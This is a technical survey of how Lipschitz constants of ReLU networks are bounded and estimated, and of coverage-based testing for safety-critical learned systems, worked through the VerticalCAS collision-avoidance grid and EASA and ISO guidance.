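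A two-layer example shows that the product can overstate L. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x. The second layer adds two numbers, which can also stretch a change by √2. The product is therefore 2, but the true constant is 1, because the two neurons are never both on at the same input and so can't both pass on a change at full strength. If the network instead computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the product is still 2 but the true constant is 0, so no fixed correction factor can make the bound exact for both networks.

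The product bound also exceeds the true Lipschitz constant in trained networks. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) trained 20 small ReLU networks to reproduce the absolute value function. Their true constants averaged 1.15, and their product bounds averaged 3.12.

The error tends to compound with depth. Luo and colleagues report a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman (2018) for wide layers whose most-stretched directions are random and independent. Under these assumptions, each additional layer makes the product too large by a further factor of about π, or about 10^24 over 50 layers. This is only a rough guide, because layers in real networks aren't independent.

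According to *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024), Szegedy and colleagues made the first attempt to estimate a network's global Lipschitz constant, in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. For the eight-layer image classifier now known as AlexNet, they calculated upper limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Multiplying these gives an upper limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. They pointed out that large limits don't prove that adversarial perturbations exist, although small enough limits would rule them out.

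### Why exact computation is hard

A ReLU network is linear in any region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off, and its steepest slope there is the spectral norm of a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest of these slopes. There can be too many regions to check, since n neurons can in principle be on or off in 2^n combinations. Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing L in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard.

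A problem about maps shows where the difficulty comes from. A connected map of towns and roads can be turned into a network with one input for each road and one ReLU neuron for each town. Each road's input enters the neuron at one end of the road with weight 1 and the neuron at the other end with weight −1, and the output is the sum of all the neurons. The slope with respect to a road's input is 1 or −1 if exactly one of its two neurons is on, and 0 otherwise, because the two weights cancel when both neurons are on. The Euclidean slope is therefore the square root of the number of roads that join a town whose neuron is on to a town whose neuron is off.

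For every way of splitting the towns into two groups, some input turns on exactly one group. So L² is the largest number of roads that any split can cut. Finding this number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, and a fast general method for computing L would solve it. Luo and colleagues add that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can even approximate L well in general.

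Exact computation is still possible for very small networks. Splittgerber's algorithm repeatedly splits the input space by whether a neuron is on or off, computes an upper bound on the slope in each part, and discards any part whose bound is below the steepest slope found so far. If it stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound. It took 21 seconds on a network with 32 hidden neurons and almost 11 hours on one with 44, and it had not finished after 12 hours on one with 48.

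### Tighter upper bounds

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which remains the standard way to improve on the product bound in the Euclidean norm. LipSDP uses the fact that a ReLU never reverses a change in its input, whereas the product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU never amplifies one, which LipSDP uses too. If a ReLU's input changes by u, its output changes by some amount a between 0 and u, so a(u − a) is never negative.

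For the absolute value network, this is enough to find the exact constant. Suppose the input changes by t and the outputs of the two neurons change by a and b. The numbers entering the neurons change by t and −t, so neither a(t − a) nor b(−t − b) is negative. Expanding the brackets confirms that

t² − (a + b)² = (t − a + b)² + 2a(t − a) + 2b(−t − b).

No term on the right can be negative, so the change in the output, a + b, is never larger in size than t. This proves that L is at most 1.

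LipSDP automates the search for such identities. It assigns a non-negative weight to each neuron's term (both weights are 2 in the example) and looks for the smallest L for which an identity of this form exists. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Splittgerber compared LipSDP's results with exact constants for three small ReLU networks.

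| Task | Hidden neurons | Product bound | LipSDP | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the age of abalone | 32 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 |
| Rating wine | 24 | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Predicting bicycle rentals | 44 | 30,848 | no valid bound | 10,802 |

The most elaborate variant of LipSDP adds terms for pairs of neurons. It gave 1.30 for the wine network and 5,895 for the bicycle network. Both are below the networks' true constants, so this variant does not always give a valid upper bound. Pauli and colleagues had already published a counterexample to it in 2021. The abalone figure also comes from this variant, so it is accurate but not a guaranteed bound. The wine figure in the table comes from the sound variant, which treats each neuron separately.

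LipSDP's main limitation is the size of its matrix, which has a row and a column for every neuron. A network with 100 layers of 100 neurons needs a matrix with about 100 million entries. The original paper split deep networks into five-layer parts and multiplied the bounds for the parts, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. ECLipsE, a 2024 method by Xu and Sivaranjani, solves one small optimization problem per layer and passes a matrix to the next, so its running time grows only in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adds that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and describes an alternative, EP-LipSDP, that keeps LipSDP's optimal bound by turning the task into an eigenvalue problem.

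Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the small programs with formulas. They computed bounds for random networks with 100 layers of up to 160 neurons. On three-layer digit classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, their best formula gave bounds between 17.3 and 19.0, compared with 18.8 to 19.9 from the earlier formula. These networks are small by current standards, and width is harder to handle than depth because each layer's matrices grow with it.

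Bounds for a small region can be lower than global ones, because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region and behave as simple linear functions there. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses this in a layer-by-layer calculation. The bound for the layers so far limits the range of each neuron's input within a ball. This range limits the neuron's slope, which tightens the bound for the next layer. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the network's slope at the ball's centre. In one of Splittgerber's networks, which has 48 hidden neurons and sorts pairs of numbers instead of using ReLUs, the exact constant is 4.23 over all inputs but 3.32 when every input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Computing the local constant took 5 seconds, and computing the global one took 6 minutes.

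Bound propagation also passes ranges forward through the network. Luo and colleagues describe an early version, Fast-Lip, which sorts neurons into those always on in the region, those always off, and those that could be either, which are called undecided here. It then bounds each partial derivative by adding the fixed contributions to the worst combination of the undecided ones, whether or not any input produces that combination. This works well when few neurons are undecided. Over the whole input space, most neurons are undecided, and the bound can be worse than the product. For the 48-neuron network, Splittgerber's version of such a bound was 25.3, while the product was 6.1.

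A verifier can also propagate bounds on the scores directly, without calculating L. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines this approach with ideas from semidefinite programming and handles networks with up to 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. It consistently certified more than the product bound or LipSDP, even on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. L is a single worst-case number for the whole network, so a certificate based only on L can guarantee much less robustness than the network has.

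### Random networks and the effect of training

Before training, a network's weights are random, and mathematicians can say quite precisely how large L is. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with a single output and normally distributed weights, scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average. If the network has d inputs, h sufficiently wide hidden layers and no added constants, its Lipschitz constant is very likely to be within a fixed factor of

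√(d · ln(e·h)) in the Euclidean norm, and d · √(ln(e·h)) in the maximum norm.

Going from 1 hidden layer to 50 raises √(ln(e·h)) only from 1 to 2.2, but it multiplies the product bound by about 10^22. Each added layer multiplies that bound by about 2.8, the spectral norm of a large square matrix of these random weights. With random added constants, Dirksen and colleagues' upper bound grows roughly with the square root of the depth, while their earlier bound grew exponentially.

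Training then makes networks steeper. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) tracked the steepest slope at any training input, which is a lower bound on L, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is an upper bound. In a fully connected network of width 256, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. At width 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and the upper bound was already around 10^27 before training.

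Khromov and Singh trained networks of increasing width and found that both bounds on steepness rose until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, then fell. The error on new data followed the same pattern, known as double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found the same peak in both bounds. Khromov and Singh also found that more wrong labels in the training data made a network steeper as long as it could still memorize them, and smoother once it no longer could.

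Luo and colleagues summarize a later mathematical model of how the product bound changes during training. In this model, the randomness from training on small batches of examples always raises the bound, while the average direction of training can raise or lower it. Noisier labels weaken the effect of the average direction, which leads to a lower bound.

### Slopes measured from samples

The steepest slope among tested inputs can never exceed L. Khromov and Singh argue that this slope is close to the constant for inputs near real data, which is the one that matters in practice. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, the steepest slope at a training point was 135.8. Testing a million points across the whole domain raised this only to 144.2, while the product was 389.1. They also took the 1,000 images where an ImageNet classifier was steepest, blended them to make a million new images,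 and found that the slopes less than doubled.

This is good evidence that the product is far too high, but the observed slope still isn't safe to use in a certificate. A million points are far too few to cover a space of 150,528 dimensions, the size of an ImageNet input, and blending images doesn't systematically search for the steepest place. If the estimate is half the true constant, the claimed radius is twice the radius that the true constant justifies. Even this estimate takes a lot of computation, because computing the slope at every ImageNet training image takes almost as much as training the network.

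More tests alone can't turn the estimate into an upper bound, because a narrow spike can always fit between the tested inputs, as with DeepGO's estimate of L. To get an upper bound, the tester has to assume something about the slopes that the tests missed.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, which uses extreme value theory to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. The tester draws a batch of random points from a ball around an input, measures at each point the slope of the difference between the winning score and a rival's, and records the steepest slope. The tester repeats this for hundreds of batches. By a theorem in statistics, if the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, converges as the batches grow, the limit must take one of three shapes. CLEVER assumes the reverse Weibull distribution, the only one of the three with a finite upper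 end, fits it to the recorded maxima, and uses that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by this constant, and it estimates the certified radius.

CLEVER works on large networks and does not depend on a particular attack. However, Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that an estimate of a lower bound on the radius is not itself a lower bound. Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead an attack or a measurement although adversarial perturbations still exist. Suppose a classifier first rounds the brightness of every pixel to one of 256 levels. Its scores then form a staircase that is flat almost everywhere, so all the sampled slopes are zero and the classifier appears perfectly robust. An attacker can still fool it by changing pixels by a few levels, about as easily as without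 the rounding.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). Their method rounds as usual when computing the scores but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the slopes, as attackers already did against masked networks. They tried it on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. A true staircase function also has no Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it.

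The reply deals with rounding that the tester knows about, but it doesn't answer the general objection. If each jump of the staircase becomes a steep ramp a trillionth of a step wide, the scores have a finite Lipschitz constant and the theory applies. Yet half a million random samples of a 784-pixel image would almost certainly miss every ramp. The fitted curve extrapolates from the sampled slopes, and a rare steep region need not follow their pattern.

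### What tests can establish

Testing can disprove a claim that L is at most c by finding two inputs whose scores differ by more than c times the distance between them. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) bases a coverage criterion on this. Concolic testing alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and analysing it symbolically to choose the next input. For Lipschitz coverage, the tester chooses a number c and a set of small input regions, and a region counts as covered once the tests include two inputs in it with a slope above c between them. High coverage therefore proves that the network is steeper than c in many places. Low coverage could mean that the network is smooth or that the search missed the steep places.

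Property testing can support a positive conclusion about smoothness, but a weaker one than a bound on L. A property tester is an algorithm that examines a function at relatively few inputs. With high probability, it must accept any function that has a given property and reject any function that is ε-far from having it. A function is ε-far from a property if at least a fraction ε of its values would have to change for it to have the property. The tester may accept or reject functions in between.

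Jha and Raskhodnikova introduced testers for the Lipschitz property in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* (2011). For a function on a line of n evenly spaced points, their tester needs a number of queries proportional to log(n)/ε. For functions of d bits with whole-number values, the number of queries is at most proportional to d²/ε. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2013) reduced the count for bits to about d/ε and extended the result to d-dimensional grids with n points per axis, where the count is about d·log(n)/ε. In these results, the distance between two inputs is the total number of grid steps between them, which corresponds to the norm with p = 1.

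The tester for bits picks a random input, flips a random bit and checks whether the output changes by more than the claimed constant allows. The check is simple, but it is difficult to prove that a function far from Lipschitz must fail it often. Such a function fails on at least roughly an ε/d fraction of all pairs of inputs that differ in one bit, so about d/ε random pairs are likely to include a failure.

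For images with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels, and ε = 1%, d·log(n)/ε is about 630,000. The actual number of tests is some constant multiple of this, but it is still tiny compared with the 10^236 or more that a complete cover can need.

Other testers examine the decision regions and need only the class that the classifier picks. *Testing Surface Area* (Kothari and colleagues, 2014) estimates the area of a region's boundary by choosing a random input, taking a short random step from it and checking whether the class changes, which happens more often when the boundary is larger. The test distinguishes regions with a boundary area of at most A from regions that are ε-far from having an area of at most 1.28A, using a number of queries proportional to 1/ε in any dimension. Neeman (2014) showed that the same method works with any factor above 1 in place of 1.28. A small boundary area means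 that the class rarely changes over a short random step, but it does not limit L, because the scores can still be very steep.

These testers need so few queries because a network counts as "far" from smooth only if the violations affect at least a fraction ε of the inputs. There are about 10^1888 possible images with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels, and almost all of them look like static. A network could pass a Lipschitz test with ε at 1% and still be extremely steep at every image recognizable as a digit. Reducing ε doesn't solve the problem. The images that differ from a given one by at most 0.1 in every pixel make up at most about one part in 10^548 of the input space, so a tester would need on the order of 10^548 queries to detect a steep region of that size.

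## Covering an operating domain: the aircraft collision-avoidance example

A covering argument is most likely to work when a classifier has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good example. VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots when to climb or descend, takes four numbers and one category as input. The European aviation regulator already asks for evidence about the whole range of conditions in which a learned system is meant to work.

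### What the regulator and the standard ask for

That range is the operational design domain (ODD). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets objectives for companies seeking approval of a learned system and describes the evidence EASA expects to accept for each objective.

| What the applicant checks | Evidence EASA anticipates |
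|---|---|
| Completeness of the data | For example, divide the input space into hypercubes and count the data points in each |
| Test data | Coverage of the whole ODD, as completely and representatively as necessary |
| Performance of the trained model | Coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters |
| Stability of the trained model | Coverage of the whole ODD, with realistic disturbances such as sensor noise |
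| Robustness in adverse conditions | Edge cases, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial test cases |

The hypercubes are only one of several suggestions, and EASA does not fix their size. It says that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. It considers formal methods promising for robustness, but notes that they still seem limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs about small regions.

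In its Concept Paper, EASA phrases all of this as what an applicant "should" do. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe it more strongly, as a mandate to prove that the ODD contains no safety gaps.

EASA is preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026), drafted in response to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had given 2026 as its date. In June 2026 EASA also released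 a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August, and Issue 02 was still the latest final version in September.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines stability more strictly. A classifier is stable on a stated domain only if its decision is the same for every input in that domain, so passing on a set of examples is not enough. A tester can check whether a decision is stable on a given domain or look for the largest domain on which it is stable. The certified radius is the answer to the second question when the domains are balls. A covering argument needs to establish that the criterion holds on each of EASA's hypercubes. The standard doesn't require a Lipschitz bound, which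 is only one way to prove stability.

ISO/IEC also distinguish local properties, which concern inputs close to a given test input, from global properties, which concern all possible inputs. They name air traffic collision avoidance as a field where global properties are practical, because engineers can state which altitudes and speeds are valid, whereas nobody can do this for the individual pixels of a photograph.

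Engineers at EASA and Collins Aerospace have tried some of these ideas on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. In their April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they found formal methods useful for checking stability and robustness, but concluded that the tools need to scale better. The report also proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. Stefani and colleagues point out that its case study did this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment. The engineers judged the result by looking at a plot, and the report doesn't specify how fine the subspaces should be.

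### The VerticalCAS grid

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center turned the idea of subspaces into a procedure that gives a numerical result. They divide the range of each variable into bins and call each combination of bins a cell. A cell is covered if at least one data point from a test falls in it, and coverage is sufficient only when every required cell is covered. The grid for VerticalCAS is as follows, where "intruder" means the other aircraft.

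| Variable | Range | Bins | Bin width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s |
| Previous advisory | 9 categories | 9 | none |

This gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. EASA's requirement to cover all pairs of parameters takes far fewer tests. Six thousand well-chosen tests can include every pair of bins, because the two variables with the most bins have 100 × 60 combinations and a tester can fit all the other pairs into the same tests. But those tests would cover only one cell in 9,216, and could easily miss a fault that occurs only when three variables take particular values.

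Stefani and colleagues first cut the grid by 99.7%, to 192,000 cells, by giving the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical speed a single bin each. The previous advisory is there to stop the system from switching back and forth between advisories, and they wanted to cover the geometry of encounters. The intruder's vertical speed needed only one bin because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios.

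Because of these two steps, a complete set of tests on the 192,000 cells would cover a much smaller domain than the one in the table. With a single bin for the previous advisory, a test run after one advisory also counts as covering the cell for the other eight, although the system may respond differently after each. Fixing the intruder's speed excludes every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder.

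The next reduction uses physics. Stefani and colleagues count an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the relative altitude is at most

h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3 · τ) feet.

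With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet, so an intruder 1,000 feet above is out of reach. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit covers the whole grid and the rule excludes nothing. Overall, the rule removes about a fifth of the cells. This assumes the intruder flies level. If both aircraft could manoeuvre, they could close the gap twice as fast, and the rule would remove only about a tenth.

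The last rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending. This halves the number of remaining cells to 76,416.

Stefani and colleagues describe the whole reduction as conservative, meaning that it discards no safety-relevant combination. For a level intruder, this is fair for the altitude limit, which allows for any manoeuvre within the speed range. It is harder to defend for the last rule. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 250 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, with 30 seconds left. The rule excludes this cell because the aircraft are moving apart. But if the system wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot's aircraft can reach the intruder's altitude in about 10 seconds once it is climbing at that rate. A tester has reason to keep the cell, since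 a test there could reveal a fatal error.

Stefani and colleagues then checked how much of the grid their existing data covered. They had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work.

| Set of cells | Number of cells | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fixing two variables | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the physical constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Each covered cell contains about 300 rows on average. The physical constraints remove more than two thirds of the covered cells, which is why coverage fell when the grid shrank. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage, since nobody had designed the scenarios to fill a grid. Their procedure also lists the missing cells, so a tester can turn each one into a new scenario. Filling the 74,415 missing cells with one data point each would take fewer than 4% as many points as the team already had, so the difficulty at this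 scale is the placement of the tests rather than their number.

The data can cover at most 9 × 6,455 cells of the full grid, or about 0.1%, because the intruder's speed never varied.

Stefani and colleagues removed cells because a variable was outside the study's scope or because they judged a situation harmless. Neither reason involves smoothness, or how fast the network's scores change. Smoothness didn't determine the bin widths either. The 30-foot width is slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and the one-second bins follow an earlier study. The procedure allows finer bins where a variable matters more for safety, but in this example the team assumed that importance was constant.

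Stefani and colleagues state that a data point in a cell shows only that someone tested the region, and that correct behaviour in the rest of the cell needs separate evidence. They cite a software engineering model in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell meets the first of these conditions.

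### Setting the cell size from smoothness

A Lipschitz bound could supply part of the missing evidence. Suppose a tester runs the network at the centre of a cell and finds a margin m. The result holds for the whole cell if the winning score cannot lose its lead within half a cell in any direction. Because feet, feet per minute and seconds are different units, it is simplest to use a separate limit for each variable. Let L_h, L_v and L_τ be the fastest rates at which the lead over any rival can shrink as relative altitude, own vertical speed and time change, and let w_h, w_v and w_τ be the widths of the cell. Moving from the centre to any other point, one variable at a time, costs at most half a width in each. So the class is the same throughout the cell if

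m > ½ · (L_h · w_h + L_v · w_v + L_τ · w_τ).

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the margin shrinks by at most 0.01 per ft, 0.001 per ft/min and 0.1 per second. Half a cell in the VerticalCAS grid is 15 ft, 100 ft/min and 0.5 seconds, so the margin can shrink by 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30. A test with a margin of 0.5 certifies its cell, but a test with a margin of 0.2 does not, so the tester has to split that cell.

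By the same calculation, the grid needs the fewest cells when each variable uses an equal share of the margin. Here, that means cells of 20 feet by 200 feet per minute by 2 seconds. This grid has 150 × 32 × 30 = 144,000 cells instead of 192,000 for the same required margin. The original grid was finer than necessary in time and too coarse in altitude.

Cells have to be smaller near each decision boundary, because the margin shrinks there. Where the margin is 0.1, each cell width has to shrink to a third of its former size, so covering the same volume takes 27 times as many cells.

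Engineers have also measured coverage by replacing the cells with balls around the data points. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues found that the result is very sensitive to the chosen radius and can even exceed 100%, presumably because overlaps between balls are counted twice. A Lipschitz bound would at least remove the arbitrary choice of radius.

All of this fails for the previous advisory, because no path of small steps leads from "climb" to "descend". A programmer can number the nine advisories from 1 to 9, but the order is arbitrary, and so is any distance calculated from it. Another common method gives each advisory its own input, set to 1 if that was the last advisory and to 0 otherwise. All the advisories are then equally far apart, and the points between them never occur in use. A Lipschitz bound still applies between advisories, but it is unlikely to help.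 The system uses the previous advisory to change its answer in some situations, and in those situations no margin can be large enough to extend a result from one advisory to another. A designer may also train a separate network for each previous advisory, in which case a bound on one network would not apply to the other eight.

The tester therefore has to treat the nine advisories as separate domains and cover each one. This raises the number of constrained cells from 76,416 to 687,744, which is still fewer than the rows of data Stefani and colleagues already had. They limit their method to variables with a meaningful order and leave purely categorical ones for separate treatment.

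### When a stable answer is wrong

The network's answer is right throughout a certified cell only if the correct advisory is also constant there, and the test oracle must be able to supply that advisory.

The VerticalCAS cells are not small enough to guarantee that the correct advice is the same throughout each one. Consider the cell in which the intruder is 600 to 630 feet above and flying level, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 800 to 1,000 feet per minute, and 30 to 31 seconds remain. In one corner of the cell, the aircraft starts 600 feet below the intruder and climbs at 1,000 feet per minute for 31 seconds, so it passes with a vertical separation of about 83 feet, which is a near mid-air collision. In the opposite corner, it starts 630 feet below, climbs at 800 feet per minute for 30 seconds and passes 230 feet below. A cautious system might give the same advice in both cases. But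 if the correct advice differs, a network smooth enough to give one answer throughout the cell is wrong in part of it.

ISO/IEC include this condition in their standard. Their stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output, and they consider it well suited to domains where the expected answers are known to be similar. They advise against using it for chaotic systems, where the slightest change in the input can change the right answer.

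Collision avoidance has an unusually good oracle. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues studied networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in *MLEAP*, the 2024 final report of a research project for EASA. The networks are meant to reproduce a set of lookup tables, so a tester can automatically compare their output with the reference answer for every table entry. An ordinary computer can run a small network 55 million times in minutes, so testing even the full VerticalCAS grid would be practical if a similar table existed and each test were a single run of the network instead of a simulated flight.

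A tester can also use a table to check whether the correct answer is constant in a cell, if the reference system has a score for each advisory at every table entry and interpolates linearly along each axis between entries. At any point inside a cell, each advisory's score is then a weighted average of its scores at the corners, with the same weights for every advisory. An advisory that scores best at all the corners therefore scores best everywhere inside. The tester only has to look up the corners, and can set aside the cells where the best advisory differs between corners.

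Comparing the network with the table shows only whether the two agree. If the table gives bad advice in some situation, a network that copies that advice still passes the test. Engineers need other evidence, such as simulated encounters, that the table itself is safe.

Most learned classifiers have no such table. Galibert and colleagues also studied a system that looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. A person has to label these photographs, and it is rarely possible to say how much a photograph can change before its correct label changes. EASA says applicants should check their data for annotation errors, among other faults, especially when people label it by hand. Galibert and colleagues concluded that no method they tried was enough by itself to judge whether a data set is complete, and that all of them need careful expert analysis.

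### Covering neurons instead of inputs

Several research groups have measured coverage inside the network instead. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. It is modeled on code coverage in ordinary software, with neurons in place of statements. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few inputs from the training data can be enough to reach 100% neuron coverage.

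They proposed stricter measures based on modified condition/decision coverage, a criterion that NASA developed and that aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. When a program's decision depends on several conditions, this criterion requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. The version for networks treats a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover the pair if the first neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron switches too. Further measures count changes in a neuron's value that don't switch it on or off.

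Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, asked whether test coverage measures can do for neural networks what code coverage does for ordinary software. In safety-related software, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then check how much of the code those tests run. If every test passes but some code never runs, the requirements are incomplete, the program does something unnecessary, or tests are missing. Ashmore and Banks identified four conditions that make this approach effective.

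- The requirements are complete.
- Engineers can break the requirements down into small units.
- The behaviour of each unit is closely linked to the structure of its code.
- Coverage is cheap to measure.

They concluded that none of the four holds for neural networks. People use a network because they can't write down complete requirements, and the link between a neuron's activity and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood. Even measuring the activity of individual neurons can be difficult, because highly optimized hardware may not expose it.

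High neuron coverage also doesn't imply robustness. Suppose a network with two hidden ReLU neurons computes the score |x| − c and answers class 1 when the score is positive. Tests at 1 and −1 each switch on one neuron, so together they reach 100% neuron coverage, and both get class 1. To change the answer at either input, an attacker has to move it by 0.5 if c is 0.5, but only by 0.001 if c is 0.999. The hidden neurons and the coverage are identical in both cases. In any network, a measure based only on hidden neurons ignores the last layer, which turns their activity into scores.

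Coverage and robustness could still be correlated among networks that people train in practice. Sun and colleagues report that tests generated to increase their coverage measures expose adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the measures can guide a search for errors, but weaker evidence about robustness, because a search that finds many adversarial examples raises the coverage score of a fragile network. Showing that coverage is correlated with robustness would require comparing both across many networks.

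Ashmore and Banks suggest other uses for these measures. A developer could compare how the network responds to the training data and to an independent test set, or look for new inputs worth adding to the training data. An operator could record which neurons are usually active and watch for unusual patterns in service. They also suggest choosing the better-covered of two networks that perform about equally well, but the example with c shows that the better-covered network may not be the more robust one.

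A practical advantage of input coverage is that a missing VerticalCAS cell corresponds to a particular encounter that a tester can simulate, whereas an inactive neuron usually doesn't correspond to any situation an engineer could name. But the later layers of a network can represent very different encounters almost identically, and similar ones very differently. Stefani and colleagues therefore regard coverage of the inputs and of the network's internal representation as complementary.

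## Smoothness as a statistical assumption that saves tests

A covering argument is meant to give certainty about every input. A tester who only needs to estimate how often a classifier fails in use can run far fewer tests than a high-dimensional cover requires, without assuming any smoothness. Assuming smoothness can reduce the number of tests further, but in this setting it is an assumption about how the system probably behaves, not a proven bound.

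### Random testing without smoothness

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in real use, and the classifier gets all of them right. If its failure rate were p or higher, it would pass each test with probability at most 1 − p, and all n with probability at most (1 − p)^n, which is less than e^(−pn). The tester can therefore claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below p once

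n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests without a failure to claim a failure rate below p. That is about 30,000 tests for a rate of 0.0001 and 3 billion for 10^−9. Jackson's figure of about 5,000 tests comes from the same calculation at 99% confidence. If one test fails, the requirement at 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/p. A computer can run a small network 3 billion times in hours, but a person who labels one image per second would need 95 years to supply the right answers.

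The derivation does not depend on the number of input coordinates. Each test passes or fails like the toss of a biased coin, and the chance of failure is the total probability of the failing inputs, whatever their shape or position. The same 30,000 tests are therefore enough for a controller with two inputs and for a camera with a million pixels, whereas a complete cover of 784 dimensions can take 10^236. Random testing needs far fewer tests because it shows only that failures are rare, and they can still occur anywhere.

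The formula holds only for the profile that supplied the tests, so it offers no protection against an adversary. If conditions change so that no input becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise at most c-fold. An attacker who always chooses a failing input puts all the probability on inputs that were almost impossible before, so c has no useful limit.

A small change to every coordinate of an input can turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose an input has 784 coordinates, each independently normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier fails whenever they add up to more than 168. This happens for about one input in a billion. An attacker who adds 0.22 to every coordinate raises the sum by about 172, which makes the classifier fail on more than half of all inputs.

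### Predicting untested outcomes from nearby tests

Random testing does not use the result of one test to predict the results of similar tests. A tester who assumes that similar inputs usually have similar outcomes can fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts, with little compute, the results of tests nobody has run. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* for a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera.

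They described each landing approach by two numbers, the glide slope angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A flight simulator turned each pair into an image, and the test failed if the network missed the runway. Their operational profile centred the angle on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree and made short distances more likely than long ones.

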